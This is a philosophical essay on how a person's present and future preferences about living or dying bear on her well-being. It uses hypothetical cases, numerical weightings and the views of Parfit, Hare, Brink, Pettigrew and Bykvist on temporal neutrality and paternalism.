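# Present wishes to live and likely future preferences: preference satisfaction, paternalism and value learning

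## The conflict and the terms needed to state it

People's preferences about their own lives change over time, sometimes so much that a person comes to reject what she once wanted most. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* points out that decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, assumed static preferences for most of its history. This convenient assumption hides a problem for any theory on which a person's good depends on what she prefers. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes the problem as finding a stable standard of well-being when the preferences that set it are unstable. The problem is most serious when the preference is about whether to be alive at all.

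Ana and Ben are hypothetical people with opposite preferences. Ana wants to go on living, and her preference for being alive during the present year has a strength of +10. If she lives, she will probably spend five later years wishing she had died, with a strength of −4 each year. Ben wants to die, and his preference for being alive during the present year has a strength of −10. If he lives, he will probably spend five later years glad to be alive, with a strength of +4 each year.

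A positive figure means a preference for being alive, a negative figure means a preference against it, and zero means indifference. The larger the number, ignoring its sign, the stronger the preference. If we add the figures, Ana's come to 10 − 20 = −10 and Ben's to −10 + 20 = +10, so the later years outweigh the present wish in both cases. Addition is disputed, and other rules are possible.

The numbers are also open to dispute. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, says it is highly contentious whether we can measure the strength of people's preferences on a common scale. Bostrom, in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, lists comparisons between the same person's preferences at different times as part of the same "notorious challenge". Ana never holds her present wish and her later one at the same time, so nobody can ask her which is stronger. If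 one unit of her present preference is really worth more than two units of her later ones, her total becomes positive and the verdict reverses.

### A person's good and right action

Philosophers use "well-being" for what is ultimately good for a person, rather than useful only as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* (2001) divides theories of well-being into hedonist, desire and objective list theories. A hedonist would judge Ana's years by how pleasant or painful they are. An objective list theorist would judge them by goods such as friendship and knowledge, which on that view benefit her whatever her attitude to them.

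Preference-satisfaction theory is a desire theory that holds that a person's life goes well to the extent that her preferences are satisfied. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, reports that most or all of the theory's defenders think satisfying a stronger desire benefits a person more and frustrating it harms her more. In standard versions, a desire is satisfied if what the person desires happens, even if she never learns of it and feels nothing.

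Preference utilitarianism, by contrast, is a theory about how to act, on which we should maximise the satisfaction of everyone's preferences, weighted by strength. In *Preference-utilitarianism and Past Preferences*, Rønnow-Rasmussen separates it into a rule that judges acts by their consequences and an underlying theory of value that makes preferences the basis of what is good. One can accept a preference-based account of a person's good but reject the rule.

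Rabinowicz illustrates the rule with a teacher who would like to cycle to the office, with a strength of +4. Two students waiting there would rather he came quickly by car, with strengths of −3 and −2 against the bicycle. The total for cycling is −1, so he ought to drive, although he prefers to cycle. Suppose that the figure for Ana's own good is −10, and that each of her two children wants her to live, with a total strength of +6 per child. Preference-satisfaction theory still implies that it would be better for Ana to die now. But preference utilitarianism also counts the children's preferences, which brings the total to +2, so it favours her survival.

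Some utilitarians treat a person's later selves rather like those children. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, considers the objection that people sometimes want reckless things, such as unprotected sex with a stranger at a high risk of HIV. He replies that utilitarianism counts future preferences as well as present ones, so the wish for quick relief must be weighed against the future selves' wish not to live with AIDS.

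### Actual and informed preferences

An actual preference is one that a person has. An informed preference is one she would have if she knew the relevant facts and reasoned without error. Many theorists moved from actual to informed preferences because of cases like one Heathwood describes. A man badly wants a slice of cherry pie and does not know that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Eating the pie would satisfy his actual desire but make him ill. If he knew the facts, he probably would not want it.

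In *The Methods of Ethics*, Henry Sidgwick discussed a version of this idea in which a person's good is what he would desire if he could perfectly foresee what attaining it would be like. John Rawls later tied a person's good to the plan of life she would choose after careful reflection on all the relevant facts. If Ben wants to die because he wrongly believes that nothing can relieve his pain, his informed preference may be to live.

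Idealising preferences also creates problems. James Griffin objected that a person gains nothing from caviar now merely because she would enjoy it after training her palate. Defenders of informed preferences replied that we should consider what a fully informed version of her would want for her actual, uninformed self. But the informed self might despise the uninformed one and wish her ill, and requiring the informed self to want what is good for her makes the theory circular.

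Heathwood's own reply still appeals to actual desires. On this view, eating the pie is good in itself for the man who wants it but bad for him overall, because it frustrates many later desires, such as the desires not to feel sick and to go on a hike. That seems a good answer to the pie case, but it makes the verdict depend on how present desires weigh against later ones, which is what is in doubt with Ana and Ben.

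Better information does not remove the conflict either. Ana may fully foresee her later misery, reason without error, and still want to live. Three years later, just as well informed, she may wish she had died. The two preferences would conflict even though both would pass a test requiring full information and sound reasoning.

### When a preference is held and what time it is about

R. M. Hare, a leading preference utilitarian, labelled preferences by when someone holds them and what time they are about. The table applies his labels, and one for preferences about the past, to Ana and Ben. "Year three" is the third of the five later years.

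| Type | Held | About | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now-for-now | Now | Now | Wants to be alive this year | Wants not to be alive this year |
| Now-for-then | Now | A later time | Wants to be alive in year three, even if she hates it by then | Wants not to be alive in year three, even if he would enjoy it |
| Then-for-then | Later | That same later time | In year three, wants not to be alive in year three | In year three, wants to be alive in year three |
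| Retrospective | Later | An earlier time | In year three, wishes she had died at the start | In year three, is glad that he did not die at the start |

The last two rows are easy to confuse because the same mood usually produces both attitudes, but a person can have one without the other. In year three, Ana may find every day unbearable and still be glad that she did not die earlier, because she saw her daughter marry in year one. She then has a then-for-then preference against being alive but no retrospective wish to have died. When she does have both, a theory should include the −4 only once for each year, or it will count the same unhappiness twice.

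Retrospective preferences also fit some definitions of preference better than others. Strohmaier and Messerli treat a preference as a mental state that compares two alternatives, here being alive at a certain time and not being alive then. Many economists have instead understood talk of preferences as shorthand for patterns of choice. That reading is hard to apply to Ana in year three, since no choice open to her could show that she would rather have died three years ago.

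Heathwood gives a milder case with the same structure. A man wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, but as the day approaches he becomes strongly averse to it. It seems best for him not to jump. If he then regrets this for years, however, perhaps he should have forced himself to jump. His old wish was now-for-then, his aversion on the day is now-for-now, and his regret is retrospective. Whether all three should count is disputed, and Hare himself counts only now-for-now and then-for-then preferences.

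### Autonomy and paternalism

The terms so far concern what is good for Ana and Ben, but we also need terms for what people may do to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes individual autonomy as the capacity to live by reasons and motives that are one's own, free of manipulative or distorting outside forces. Accounts of autonomy usually include competency conditions, such as rational thought and self-control, and authenticity conditions, which often require that a person can reflect on her desires and endorse them.

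The philosopher Joel Feinberg separated four meanings of "autonomy": the capacity to govern oneself, the actual condition of doing so, a personal ideal, and a set of rights that express a person's sovereignty over herself. The difference between the capacity and the rights matters most here. Ana's capacity to think clearly about her future is a fact about her, while her right to make the decision obliges everyone else to respect it.

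The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* gives three conditions for an act to be paternalistic: it interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the person interfering does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her good. A doctor who detains Ben purely for Ben's sake meets all three conditions, but a brother who stops him only to spare the family a scandal does not meet the third. If a wife hides her own sleeping pills from a husband who may be suicidal, it is unclear whether she has limited his liberty.

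Soft paternalism permits interference only with choices that are involuntary or uninformed. Hard paternalism also permits interference with some voluntary, informed choices. In the usual illustration, from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge, and nobody can warn him because he does not speak the language. A soft paternalist may hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and wants to die, the soft paternalist must let him cross, but a hard paternalist may sometimes still stop him.

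Ben's case is less straightforward than the bridge case because the fact he may be missing is about himself. If he has never heard that people in his position usually become glad to be alive, a soft paternalist can delay him to tell him. If he has heard it, believes it and still wants to die, and his choice is voluntary, then only hard paternalism would permit anyone to stop him.

### Three separate questions

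Disputes about people like Ana and Ben tend to treat three questions as one: what would be best for the person, who has the authority to decide, and what anyone, including the person herself, can know about her later preferences.

Someone who says "we can't be sure she will regret it, so we should leave her alone" is using uncertainty about the future to answer a question about authority. That reason would disappear if the forecast became certain, which is probably not what the speaker meant. "It is her life" is a claim about authority, and it doesn't show that living on is better for her.

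We can put numbers on the knowledge question. Let *p* be the probability that Ana's five bad years happen, and suppose that otherwise she would be indifferent to being alive in those years. Her expected total is then 10 − 20*p*, which is negative only if *p* is above one half. "Probably" could mean 0.55 or 0.95. The expected total is −1 at 0.55 and −9 at 0.95, so a modest error in the forecast could change the sign of the total in the first case but probably not in the second.

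If the forecast is certain, the strengths of Ana's preferences are comparable, and adding them up is the right way to measure her good, then dying now would be better for her than living on, whatever she says today. It still would not follow that anyone may kill her or withhold treatment she has asked for.

The second claim follows from the first only with the further premise that a benefit to a person is enough to make it permissible to impose that benefit on her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on paternalism argues that this premise is very implausible because it ignores the means people use to promote good and the difference between good done with someone's consent and good forced on her. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) sets out an argument, common among liberals, that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whether or not its consequences are bad on the whole. Mill's principle,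 the starting point of Dworkin's *Paternalism*, likewise rules out telling an adult what to do with his life for his own benefit.

The three questions are not completely separate. If part of Ana's good is to run her own life, then overriding her makes her worse off in a way the figures above leave out. A preference-satisfaction theorist can include this by counting her preference against interference at whatever strength it has, but a large enough benefit could still outweigh it. A right to decide is supposed to hold even when the total favours interference. Preference utilitarians who apply their rule directly to each act cannot recognise such a right, so they settle the question of authority by answering the other two and counting the effects on everyone else.

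Ana's and Ben's numbers mirror each other exactly, but summing their preferences seems to favour different kinds of act. In Ben's case, it favours keeping him alive against his will, which many people would accept in at least some circumstances. In Ana's case, it favours ending a life that she wants to continue, which almost nobody would accept. If both reactions are sound, something besides the sum of preferences must explain the difference.

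## Which moment's preferences count towards a person's good

Simple addition gave −10 for Ana and +10 for Ben. Other rules select or weight preferences differently, and some reverse both conclusions. Death scores 0 throughout, though this is open to dispute, and a positive total means that living on is better for the person than dying now.

To compare the rules, we also need figures for now-for-then preferences. Suppose Ana now wants to be alive in each later year, even if she hates it by then, with a strength of +3 per year. Ben now wants not to be alive in each later year, even if he would enjoy it, with a strength of −3 per year. Over five years, these preferences total +15 and −15.

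### Only present preferences

On the simplest rule, a person's good depends only on the preferences she has now. Ana's total is then 10 + 15 = +25 and Ben's is −25, so living on is better for Ana and dying is better for Ben. Their later preferences make no difference, even if everyone can foresee them with certainty.

The best-known view of this kind is a theory of rational action, the Present-aim Theory, which Parfit (1984) defends in *Reasons and Persons*. It holds that a person has most reason to do what would best fulfil her present desires. Parfit contrasts it with the Self-interest Theory, on which she has most reason to do what would be best for her over her whole life. As an account of a person's good, the present-only rule has the awkward result that its answer changes over time. It implies this year that living on is good for Ana, and in year three that the same life is bad for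 her. Her reasons for action may well change from year to year, but we would expect a single answer to whether a longer life is better for her on the whole.

The rule also implies that a man of twenty who doesn't care what happens to him at sixty does himself no harm by ruining his health. Defenders can reply that most people do care about their future, so their present preferences already reflect this. Parfit adds that one version of the Present-aim Theory requires equal concern for all parts of one's life. But if the young man has to care about being sixty whether he wants to or not, his future matters for some reason other than his present preferences.

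### Preferences that count only while someone has them

Hare's "requirement of prudence" counts future preferences too. Rønnow-Rasmussen (1993) reports in *Logic, Facts and Representation* that Hare thought our overriding preference should be to maximise the satisfaction of our now-for-now and then-for-then preferences. This yields the same −10 for Ana and +10 for Ben. If we also counted their now-for-then preferences, the totals would be +5 and −5, so excluding them reverses the result in both cases.

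Hare called the requirement a simplifying assumption. He wanted to avoid the philosopher Richard Brandt's question of whether a desire counts for more if it lasts longer. Does a sadistic wish that lasts one angry hour count only 1/720 as much as a wish that lasts a month? The question is pressing for now-for-then preferences, because a person can have one for decades before the time it concerns. Hajdin (1990), in *External and Now-For-Then Preferences in Hare's Theory*, says that the requirement can easily look ad hoc, and Hare later thought he could do without it.

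Brandt had a separate reason for ignoring old preferences, which Pettigrew (2018) discusses in *Choosing for Changing Selves*. Brandt wrote that we should think it "strange" for a person deciding what to do for himself to base the decision partly on what he wanted ten years ago. What he wanted back then for today was a now-for-then preference, so anyone who agrees with Brandt has a reason to exclude such preferences from the start. Brandt used the point against desire-satisfaction versions of utilitarianism, which seem unable to explain why such a decision would be strange.

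Excluding now-for-then preferences also has odd results. Rønnow-Rasmussen wants the willpower to refuse his next cigarette, but he knows that in an hour he will want to smoke it. Hare's rule counts the craving and ignores the wish to resist it. Hare could answer that the smoker will also have then-for-then preferences against being ill, and that these may outweigh the craving.

The philosopher Ingmar Persson raises a harder objection. Suppose a person expects her preferences to change because her later grasp of the facts will be confused or incomplete. Giving way to those later preferences seems imprudent. Hare could reply that he has already excluded irrational preferences, meaning those that would not survive thorough exposure to facts and logic. Rønnow-Rasmussen answers that whether a preference survives depends on who has it. The same wish to die might disappear if Ana confronted the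 facts today, yet survive if she confronted them in year three, because she had changed so much. It would then pass Hare's test even if she saw her situation less clearly than she does now.

### Counting every preference equally

The most inclusive rule counts all of a person's preferences, whenever she has them and whatever time they are about. Bricker (1980) says in *Prudence* that a prudent person acts to get what she wants, has wanted or will want. Bricker assigns a number to how much the person values each possible life at each moment, then combines the numbers from birth to death without favouring any moment.

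The inclusive rule counts Ana's now-for-then preferences, which raise her total to 10 − 20 + 15 = +5. It must then count her retrospective preferences too. If in each later year she wishes she had died at the start, in addition to being unhappy that year, her total becomes negative again if the wish has a strength greater than 1 per year. The rule must also count her preferences from before this year, so if she spent twenty years wanting to reach old age whatever it was like, those years belong in the sum.

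Tomasik weighs present preferences against future ones, and is also inclined to count past preferences. He tentatively thinks that ignoring a grandfather's dying wish violates a preference that still matters, even though the grandfather will never know.

Preferences held at different moments can also be either added or averaged. Bricker imagines a man with incurable cancer who can take his own life or suffer a final year of physical and mental deterioration, which he has always thought would have no value. Suppose that at every moment he gives the longer life a value of 100 and the shorter one a value of 101, and that they last 51 and 50 years. The sums are 5,100 and 5,050, so adding favours the longer life even though he always preferred the shorter one. The averages are 100 and 101, which favour the shorter life, so Bricker prefers averaging. In Ana's case, with death fixed at 0, averaging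 over her six years changes −10 to about −1.7, which is still negative, so the verdict stays the same.

The main objection to the inclusive rule is that it counts desires a person no longer has. Parfit describes someone who, between the ages of 7 and 24, wanted above all to be a poet, and wanted this even if he later lost the desire. He no longer wants to write poems, though he thinks poetry is as worthwhile as ever. If all his desires count equally, he has a strong reason to write poems now, which most people would find hard to believe.

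Parfit's other example shows how large the effect can be. A man works for fifty years to save Venice, then loses interest because of a new passion. If his old desire had a strength of 5 per year, it contributes 250 to the total. If his new passion has a strength of 10 and he has five years left, it contributes only 50. It would be worse for him to stop paying into the Venice fund, even though he will never again want to pay.

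Bricker's best case for counting past preferences is that of a man who has devoted his whole life to the ambition of writing a masterpiece and winning fame after his death. He finishes the book just as a deadly disease strikes, and in his last moments he calmly decides that he cares nothing about fame. In his youth, he would probably have refused to leave the decision about publishing to this altered later self. In this case, it is less absurd to give a lifetime of effort some weight against a change of heart at the very end.

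An alternative, which Bricker calls future-directed prudence, counts only present and future preferences. The former poet's childhood ambition then no longer counts. Parfit objects that this view gives up the principle that it makes no difference when a person has a desire. If a man may ignore what he used to want because he doesn't want it now, why must he give full weight to what he will want later but doesn't want now? Ana could ask the same question of anyone who tells her to defer to her feelings in year three.

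### Conditional desires and the wish to live

Many past desires stop counting simply because the person wanted the thing only if she would still want it when the time came. Parfit's example is a wish to swim when the moon rises later that night. Bricker's is a diner who wants dessert but will be too full to want it after the meal. Even before the meal, the diner prefers to go without dessert if he won't want it by then, so his present and later preferences agree.

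Parfit suggests that when we want something for the satisfaction it will bring, our desire is often conditional on our still having it later. Once the desire has gone, fulfilling it would bring no satisfaction. Other desires are unconditional. Suppose someone meets a stranger on a train, hears about her ambitions and strongly wants her to succeed, while knowing that he will soon stop thinking about her. He wants her to succeed whether or not he still cares when she does.

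Some unconditional desires rest on values or ideals, and a person may lose such a desire because she has changed her mind about what is worth wanting. Parfit thinks she can then usually ignore the old desire, since she now rejects the ideal behind it, though not if she regards the change as a corruption. But the poet's desire faded without any change in his values, so he can't dismiss it as a mistake.

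A wish to live can be any of these kinds. We could ask Ana, "Do you want to be alive in year three even if you no longer want to be alive by then?" In the example, she would say yes. But a woman who wants to live because she enjoys her friends and her garden might say no. Without the now-for-then preferences, her total under the inclusive rule would fall from +5 to −10. A woman who wants to see her children grow up, or who believes that people should never give up on life, would be more likely to say yes.

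Ben's wish to die can vary in the same way. If he wants to die only because he is in pain, he probably does not want to be dead in a later year that he would enjoy. If he thinks living in dependence on others is undignified, he may want to be dead even in years when he would be content.

Real wishes to live are probably partly conditional and partly unconditional. If only one of Ana's three units per year is unconditional, her total under the inclusive rule is 10 − 20 + 5 = −5. This does not affect the +10 for the present year, because she has that preference during the year it is about.

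### The case for temporal neutrality

Temporal neutrality is the view that the timing of a good or harm within a person's life does not matter in itself. Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, explains that it requires equal concern for all parts of a life. A distant benefit may count for less because it is less likely, but not merely because it is distant. Sidgwick treated this equal concern as central to the ordinary idea of rationality. Thomas Nagel argued in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) that someone who ignores her own future fails to see the present as just one time among others.

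Brink's main argument appeals to compensation. A woman who puts up with unpleasant dental care now is compensated by having healthy teeth later, but if she suffers for a stranger's benefit, she gets nothing back unless the stranger repays her. This would explain why we may balance harms against benefits more freely within one life than between two.

The argument fits Ben better than Ana. Ben gets five years that he is glad to have if he endures this one, but if Ana gives up this year to avoid five bad ones, she will not be alive to enjoy the relief. Brink could answer that the beneficiary is the whole person rather than one stage of her, and that a shorter life can be better as a whole.

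Parfit (1983) challenges people who are neutral between times by pointing out that they are usually not neutral between persons. In *Rationality and Time*, he imagines a clear-thinking man, Proximus, who cares less about pains the further off they are, and who postpones pains even when he knows that this will make them much worse. A self-interested critic might tell him that a pain is no less painful for being later. Proximus can reply that a pain is no less painful for being someone else's, yet the critic ignores other people's pains. The critic then has to explain why it can matter who feels a pain but not when they feel it.

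Parfit also describes a patient who wakes up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. Either he had a ten-hour operation yesterday, in great pain, or he will have a one-hour operation later today that hurts just as much. Most people in his place would hope that they had already had the ten-hour operation. This suggests that we don't regard all departures from temporal neutrality as irrational. This preference is weaker evidence about a person's lifetime good, since the patient could be relieved and still admit that ten hours of agony made his life worse than one hour would have.

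Brink replies to the comparison between times and persons by asking who, other than the whole person, could be compensated for a sacrifice. A momentary self doesn't last long enough to make a sacrifice and then benefit from it. Longer segments of a life overlap, so any moment belongs to countless segments, and choosing one of them would be arbitrary. Most of what people aim at, including long projects and being a certain kind of person, also takes much of a lifetime.

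Parfit has another argument for discounting the future, based on the psychological links between a person's earlier and later selves, such as memories and intentions that she later carries out. Because these links usually weaken over time, he thinks a person can rationally care less about her distant future. If Ana cared about each later year 40 per cent as much as she cared about this one, her total would be 10 − 0.4 × 20 = +2.

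Brink objects that this would give an addict less reason to recover the more recovery would change him. That is uncomfortable, although the addict could still have some reason to recover. Brink's better objection is that weakly linked years are still equally parts of one life. In judging how well Ana's whole life goes, it is hard to see why year three should count for less because she will remember little of this year by then.

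Even if temporal neutrality is correct, it does not settle the choice between Hare's rule and Bricker's. It means we should not discount a harm in year three because of its date. We still need to know whether being alive in year three is a harm to Ana, given that it satisfies a preference she has now and frustrates one she will have then.

### The special claim of present values

Giving a person's present and later preferences equal weight is hardest to accept when they rest on opposed values. Nagel describes a man who values sex, spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. He might treat both sets of values as mere preferences and keep open the option of a respectable middle age. But if he is convinced his later values are worthless, he may refuse to let them influence him now.

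Parfit compares values with beliefs and thinks that a rational agent must give priority to the values he now accepts. A person can say that something is true although he used to doubt it and may doubt it again, but he can't honestly say that it is true and that he doesn't now believe it. If he expects to become wiser and can already tell which view he will then hold, he has in effect adopted that view now.

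The young man may seem arrogant if he assumes that he is more likely to be right now than in middle age. Parfit replies that it is just as arrogant for him to assume that he is more likely to be right than other people. If humility requires him to give equal weight to his middle-aged values, it also requires him to give equal weight to the values of everyone else who seems as likely to be right. The worry about arrogance therefore does not support giving equal weight to all his own values but not to other people's.

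Suppose Ana believes that life is worth living even in misery, and foresees that she will lose this belief. Parfit's argument implies that she need not defer to a later view she thinks is mistaken. But this conclusion only concerns how Ana should deliberate. Her sister may think neither outlook is better than the other, and if so, she has no such reason to favour the earlier one when she asks what would be best for Ana. The argument also doesn't cover changes in preference that involve no new values. If Ana will wish not to be living through her later days only because they are unbearable, she can't dismiss that wish now as a mistaken ideal.

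Parfit's best-known case of foreseen corruption concerns a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia. He has socialist ideals and will inherit vast estates in several years, but he fears that his ideals will fade. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He then makes her promise not to consent, even if he later asks her to. A rule that gives equal weight to his present and future preferences seems to require him to keep something for the landowner he may become.

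Brink answers that a person's later ideals depend partly on what he does now, so the nobleman may be able to avoid the conflict by living in a way that preserves his ideals. If he can't, Brink looks at the merits of the ideals. When only the later ones are worthwhile, they alone give him reasons. When both are worthwhile, he should aim for substantial success in each, even if that means pursuing his present ideals less fully. If that is impossible, he could settle for modest success in both, or choose between them by a fair method such as tossing a coin.

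Ana may be able to find such a compromise. If she will later be free to refuse treatment that keeps her alive, she could live through this year and avoid the five bad ones, which would score +10 on Hare's rule. Ben can't do the same, because his bad year comes first.

However, a preference-satisfaction theorist can't simply adopt Brink's solution, because it ranks ideals by how worthwhile they are, and the theory ranks preferences by their strength. A theorist who says that the nobleman's socialism counts for more because it is the better ideal is using a standard that doesn't come from anyone's preferences.

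### Giving different selves different weights

Pettigrew treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. Each self has a utility function, which assigns a number to how much that self values each possible outcome. A person should choose the option with the highest expected value after averaging these utilities:

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × (*α*₁*U*₁ + *α*₂*U*₂ + … + *α*ₙ*U*ₙ)

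Here *a* is the option, *s* is a possible state of the world, and *P*(*s*) is the probability that the person now gives to that state if she chooses *a*. *U*₁ to *U*ₙ are the utilities that her different selves give to the result, and *α*₁ to *α*ₙ are their weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1.

Pettigrew averages only the utilities, because he thinks a person's current probabilities, if rational, already take proper account of what she believed in the past and may come to believe. Someone who chooses for a group can fairly use her own best estimate of the facts, but the others could complain if she consulted only her own values.

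In this framework, each utility covers a whole outcome, including everything the self cares about in the past and future. Suppose Ana's present self gives +10 to living on and each of her five later selves gives −4. If her present self has weight *α* and the later selves share the rest equally, the total is 10*α* − 4(1 − *α*), or 14*α* − 4. With equal weights, *α* is one sixth and the total is about −1.7. The total is positive when *α* exceeds two sevenths, that is, when each later self has less than half the weight of the present one.

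We can also find this threshold by giving the present year a weight of 1 and each later year a weight of *w*. Ana's total is then 10 − 20*w* and Ben's is −10 + 20*w*, so both are zero when *w* is 0.5. At *w* = 0.4, Ana's total is +2 and Ben's is −2, which reverses both verdicts. If the five bad years are uncertain, with a probability of 0.8, and Ana would otherwise be indifferent to those years, her total is 10 − 16*w*, which is positive when *w* is below 0.625 rather than 0.5.

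The formula allows many weightings. Putting all the weight on the present self gives the present-only rule, and spreading it evenly gives a version of Bricker's. Pettigrew argues against one general restriction, Brandt's view that past selves must always have zero weight.

Pettigrew begins his argument with Roshni, whose grandmother worked long hours and put her own interests on hold to give her a good education. The grandmother has since died. Roshni leans slightly against going to university, but she knows her grandmother wanted her to go, and it seems reasonable for her to let this tip the balance. Pettigrew then describes Blandine, who spent years preparing for a life in music and gave up time with her friends to do it. Two weeks ago she lost that ambition and came to value physics instead. The sacrifices her earlier selves made helped her win a university place, so Pettigrew thinks she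 too may give their wishes some weight.

One might object that the grandmother kept her values until she died, whereas Blandine abandoned hers. Pettigrew replies that Blandine's earlier selves never changed their minds either, because they still held their values when they ceased to exist. But this reply treats selves much like separate people. The more separate Ben's selves are, the more his bad year looks like a burden that one person bears for others, and the less Brink's point about compensation helps to justify it.

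Some apparent changes of preference may not be changes at all. Pettigrew considers Bill, a lifelong atheist who is terrified on his deathbed and wants a priest. Brandt suggested that we could ignore this desire because it is not "ideal". Pettigrew points out that if Bill's past values also have a weight of zero, nothing is left to settle what Bill should do. On his account, Bill still has his old values and feels tempted to act against them. By contrast, Brenda converts after standing day after day before Michelangelo's *Pietà*, and is then fatally injured on her way home. Her wish for a priest expresses what she now values. Before we give Ben's wish to die a strength of −10, we would need to know whether he is more like Bill or Brenda.

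Pettigrew also acknowledges that his rule can give different answers when we describe the same outcomes in more or less detail. He proposes describing them in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves will ever care about. For Ana, we would have to divide "living on" into lives in which she sees her daughter marry and lives in which she does not, even if she gives no thought to weddings today.

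The most serious objection is that the result depends almost entirely on the choice of weights. Ana's total can be anything from −4, if only her later selves count, to +10, if only her present self does. Pettigrew can reply that the other rules also assign weights implicitly, and that we can at least argue about weights case by case, as he does with Blandine. But Blandine owes something to her past selves because they made sacrifices that benefited her, whereas Ana's later selves have done nothing for her. They have a claim because they must live with what she chooses, and the formula does not determine how much that should count against what she wants now.

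## When the choice changes the preferences that will judge it

The rules discussed so far treat a person's later preferences as given and specify how much they count. Often, though, what she will prefer depends on what she chooses now. Bykvist gives the example of someone who can either teach philosophy in Oxford or play the folk fiddle professionally in Sweden, and who will come to prefer whichever life she chooses. He also describes someone who knows that he will wish he were single if he marries, and wish he were married if he stays single. Neither can decide just by asking which life they will prefer later, because the first will be glad of either choice and the second will regret either.

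### A grid of possible lives

Bykvist sets out such cases in a grid. Each row is a life the person might lead, and each column is a life she is judging. Each number shows what her attitude to the column's life as a whole would be if she led the row's life. Positive numbers again mean that she is in favour, and negative ones that she is against. For simplicity, he assumes that all the lives are equally long and that her attitudes stay the same throughout each one. He has already excluded irrational and inauthentic attitudes.

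Suppose that Clara is choosing between the fiddle and philosophy, and that her attitudes match the numbers in what Bykvist calls Case 4.

| | Attitude to the fiddler's life | Attitude to the philosopher's life |
|---|---|---|
| If she becomes a fiddler | 0 | −2 |
| If she becomes a philosopher | 8 | 6 |

Clara would prefer the fiddler's life whichever life she led. If she were a fiddler, she would be indifferent to her life but would dislike the idea of being a philosopher. If she were a philosopher, she would like her life but would like the idea of being a fiddler more.

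Bykvist applies two principles to this case, and both look plausible:

- **World-Bound Well-Being:** a life is good for a person if and only if she would favour it while leading it.
- **Dominance:** if a person would prefer one life to another whichever of the two she led, the first is better for her.

World-Bound Well-Being implies that the fiddler's life is not good for Clara, because she would be indifferent to it, and that the philosopher's life is good for her. A life that is not good for her can't be better for her than one that is, so the fiddler's life is not better. This contradicts Dominance, which implies that the fiddler's life is better because 0 is greater than −2 and 8 is greater than 6.

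The argument depends only on the order of the numbers within each row and on whether Clara favours each life while leading it, so it would work even if we could never compare the strength of a fiddler's attitudes with that of a philosopher's.

### The solutions Bykvist rejects

One response is to count only informed preferences. Bykvist answers that what a well-informed person wants still depends on her character, and the two lives would give Clara different characters. A bachelor who learns that he would dislike being married may change his mind if he wants to marry only on the condition that he would like it, but not if he wants to marry because he thinks marriage is sacred. Stipulating that ideal attitudes always match what is objectively worth wanting would make the attitudes redundant.

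A second option is to say that lives are good or bad only relative to a set of attitudes. Neither life is good for Clara relative to her attitudes as a fiddler, but both are good relative to her attitudes as a philosopher. These statements are consistent, but they mostly repeat the grid, and we wanted to know what is good for Clara without qualification. Bykvist calls this option a last resort and says little more against it. Someone who doubts that there is an unqualified answer could reasonably accept this option.

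We could instead defer to the attitudes the person ends up with. In the original career example, this makes philosophy better for her if she becomes a philosopher and the fiddle better if she becomes a fiddler. She can't use that to decide, because she would need to know what she will do before working out what she ought to do. We could avoid this by always using the attitudes people have in the real world. But if Clara is a philosopher, we would have to judge her possible life as a fiddler by a philosopher's tastes, however much that life would have changed them.

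Many economists would keep Dominance and drop World-Bound Well-Being, because they think we can only say that one life is better or worse than another. Bykvist replies with a case in which Clara would feel −20 towards both lives if she became a fiddler and +20 towards both if she became a philosopher. Whichever she became, she would have no preference between the two lives, so the economists would have to call them equally good for her, even though she would hate her life as a fiddler and love her life as a philosopher.

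Dominance can also lead to a circle with three lives. Suppose that Clara's ranking, from best to worst, would be 3, 1, 2 if she led life 1; 1, 2, 3 if she led life 2; and 2, 3, 1 if she led life 3. Life 1 is then better than life 2, life 2 is better than life 3, and life 3 is better than life 1, although her preferences within each life are consistent.

Adding up each column would give every life a single score, but in the case with −20 and +20 both columns add up to zero, so the two lives again come out equal. The totals can also depend on lives outside the comparison. Suppose Clara would feel 0 towards the fiddle and 20 towards philosophy whichever of the two she chose, which gives totals of 0 and 40. If she could also become a nurse, and would then feel 50 towards the fiddle and 5 towards philosophy, the totals become 50 and 45. The fiddler's life now scores higher because of attitudes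 Clara would have only as a nurse.

The last option is to use the whole of each row, for example by making a deduction for regret. A simple version takes Clara's attitude to the life she leads and subtracts the amount by which she prefers her favourite alternative. Suppose she again feels 0 towards the fiddle and 20 towards philosophy in both lives, but as a philosopher she would feel 100 towards some third life. The fiddler's life scores 0 − 20 = −20, and the philosopher's scores 20 − 80 = −60. A life she loves counts as bad for her merely because she would love another more. Bykvist adds that her attitude to her life as a whole already reflects any regret she feels, so the deduction is redundant.

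### The diagonal rule

Bykvist's own solution uses only the diagonal of the grid, from top left to bottom right. It compares how Clara would feel about the fiddler's life as a fiddler (0) with how she would feel about the philosopher's life as a philosopher (6), so philosophy is better for her. The rule keeps World-Bound Well-Being and gives up Dominance. In *Prudence for changing selves* (2006), Bykvist applies the same idea to what a person ought to choose for her own sake.

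Giving up Dominance seems right in Clara's case. The 8 in the grid measures her enthusiasm, as a philosopher, for a life she would care little for if she led it. The rule also gives a sensible answer about marriage. Suppose the man's attitude towards his own life would be −2 if he married and 6 if he stayed single. Under the rule, he should stay single, even though his attitude towards marriage would then be 8 and he would always wish he had married.

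The rule sometimes requires us to compare how strongly two possible versions of a person favour their lives. Bykvist points out that we often make such comparisons between people, as when we say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath. Even if we can't make them precisely, the rule still ranks a life the person would favour above a life she would be indifferent to, and ranks both above a life she would disfavour. This is enough to settle both Clara's case and the bachelor's.

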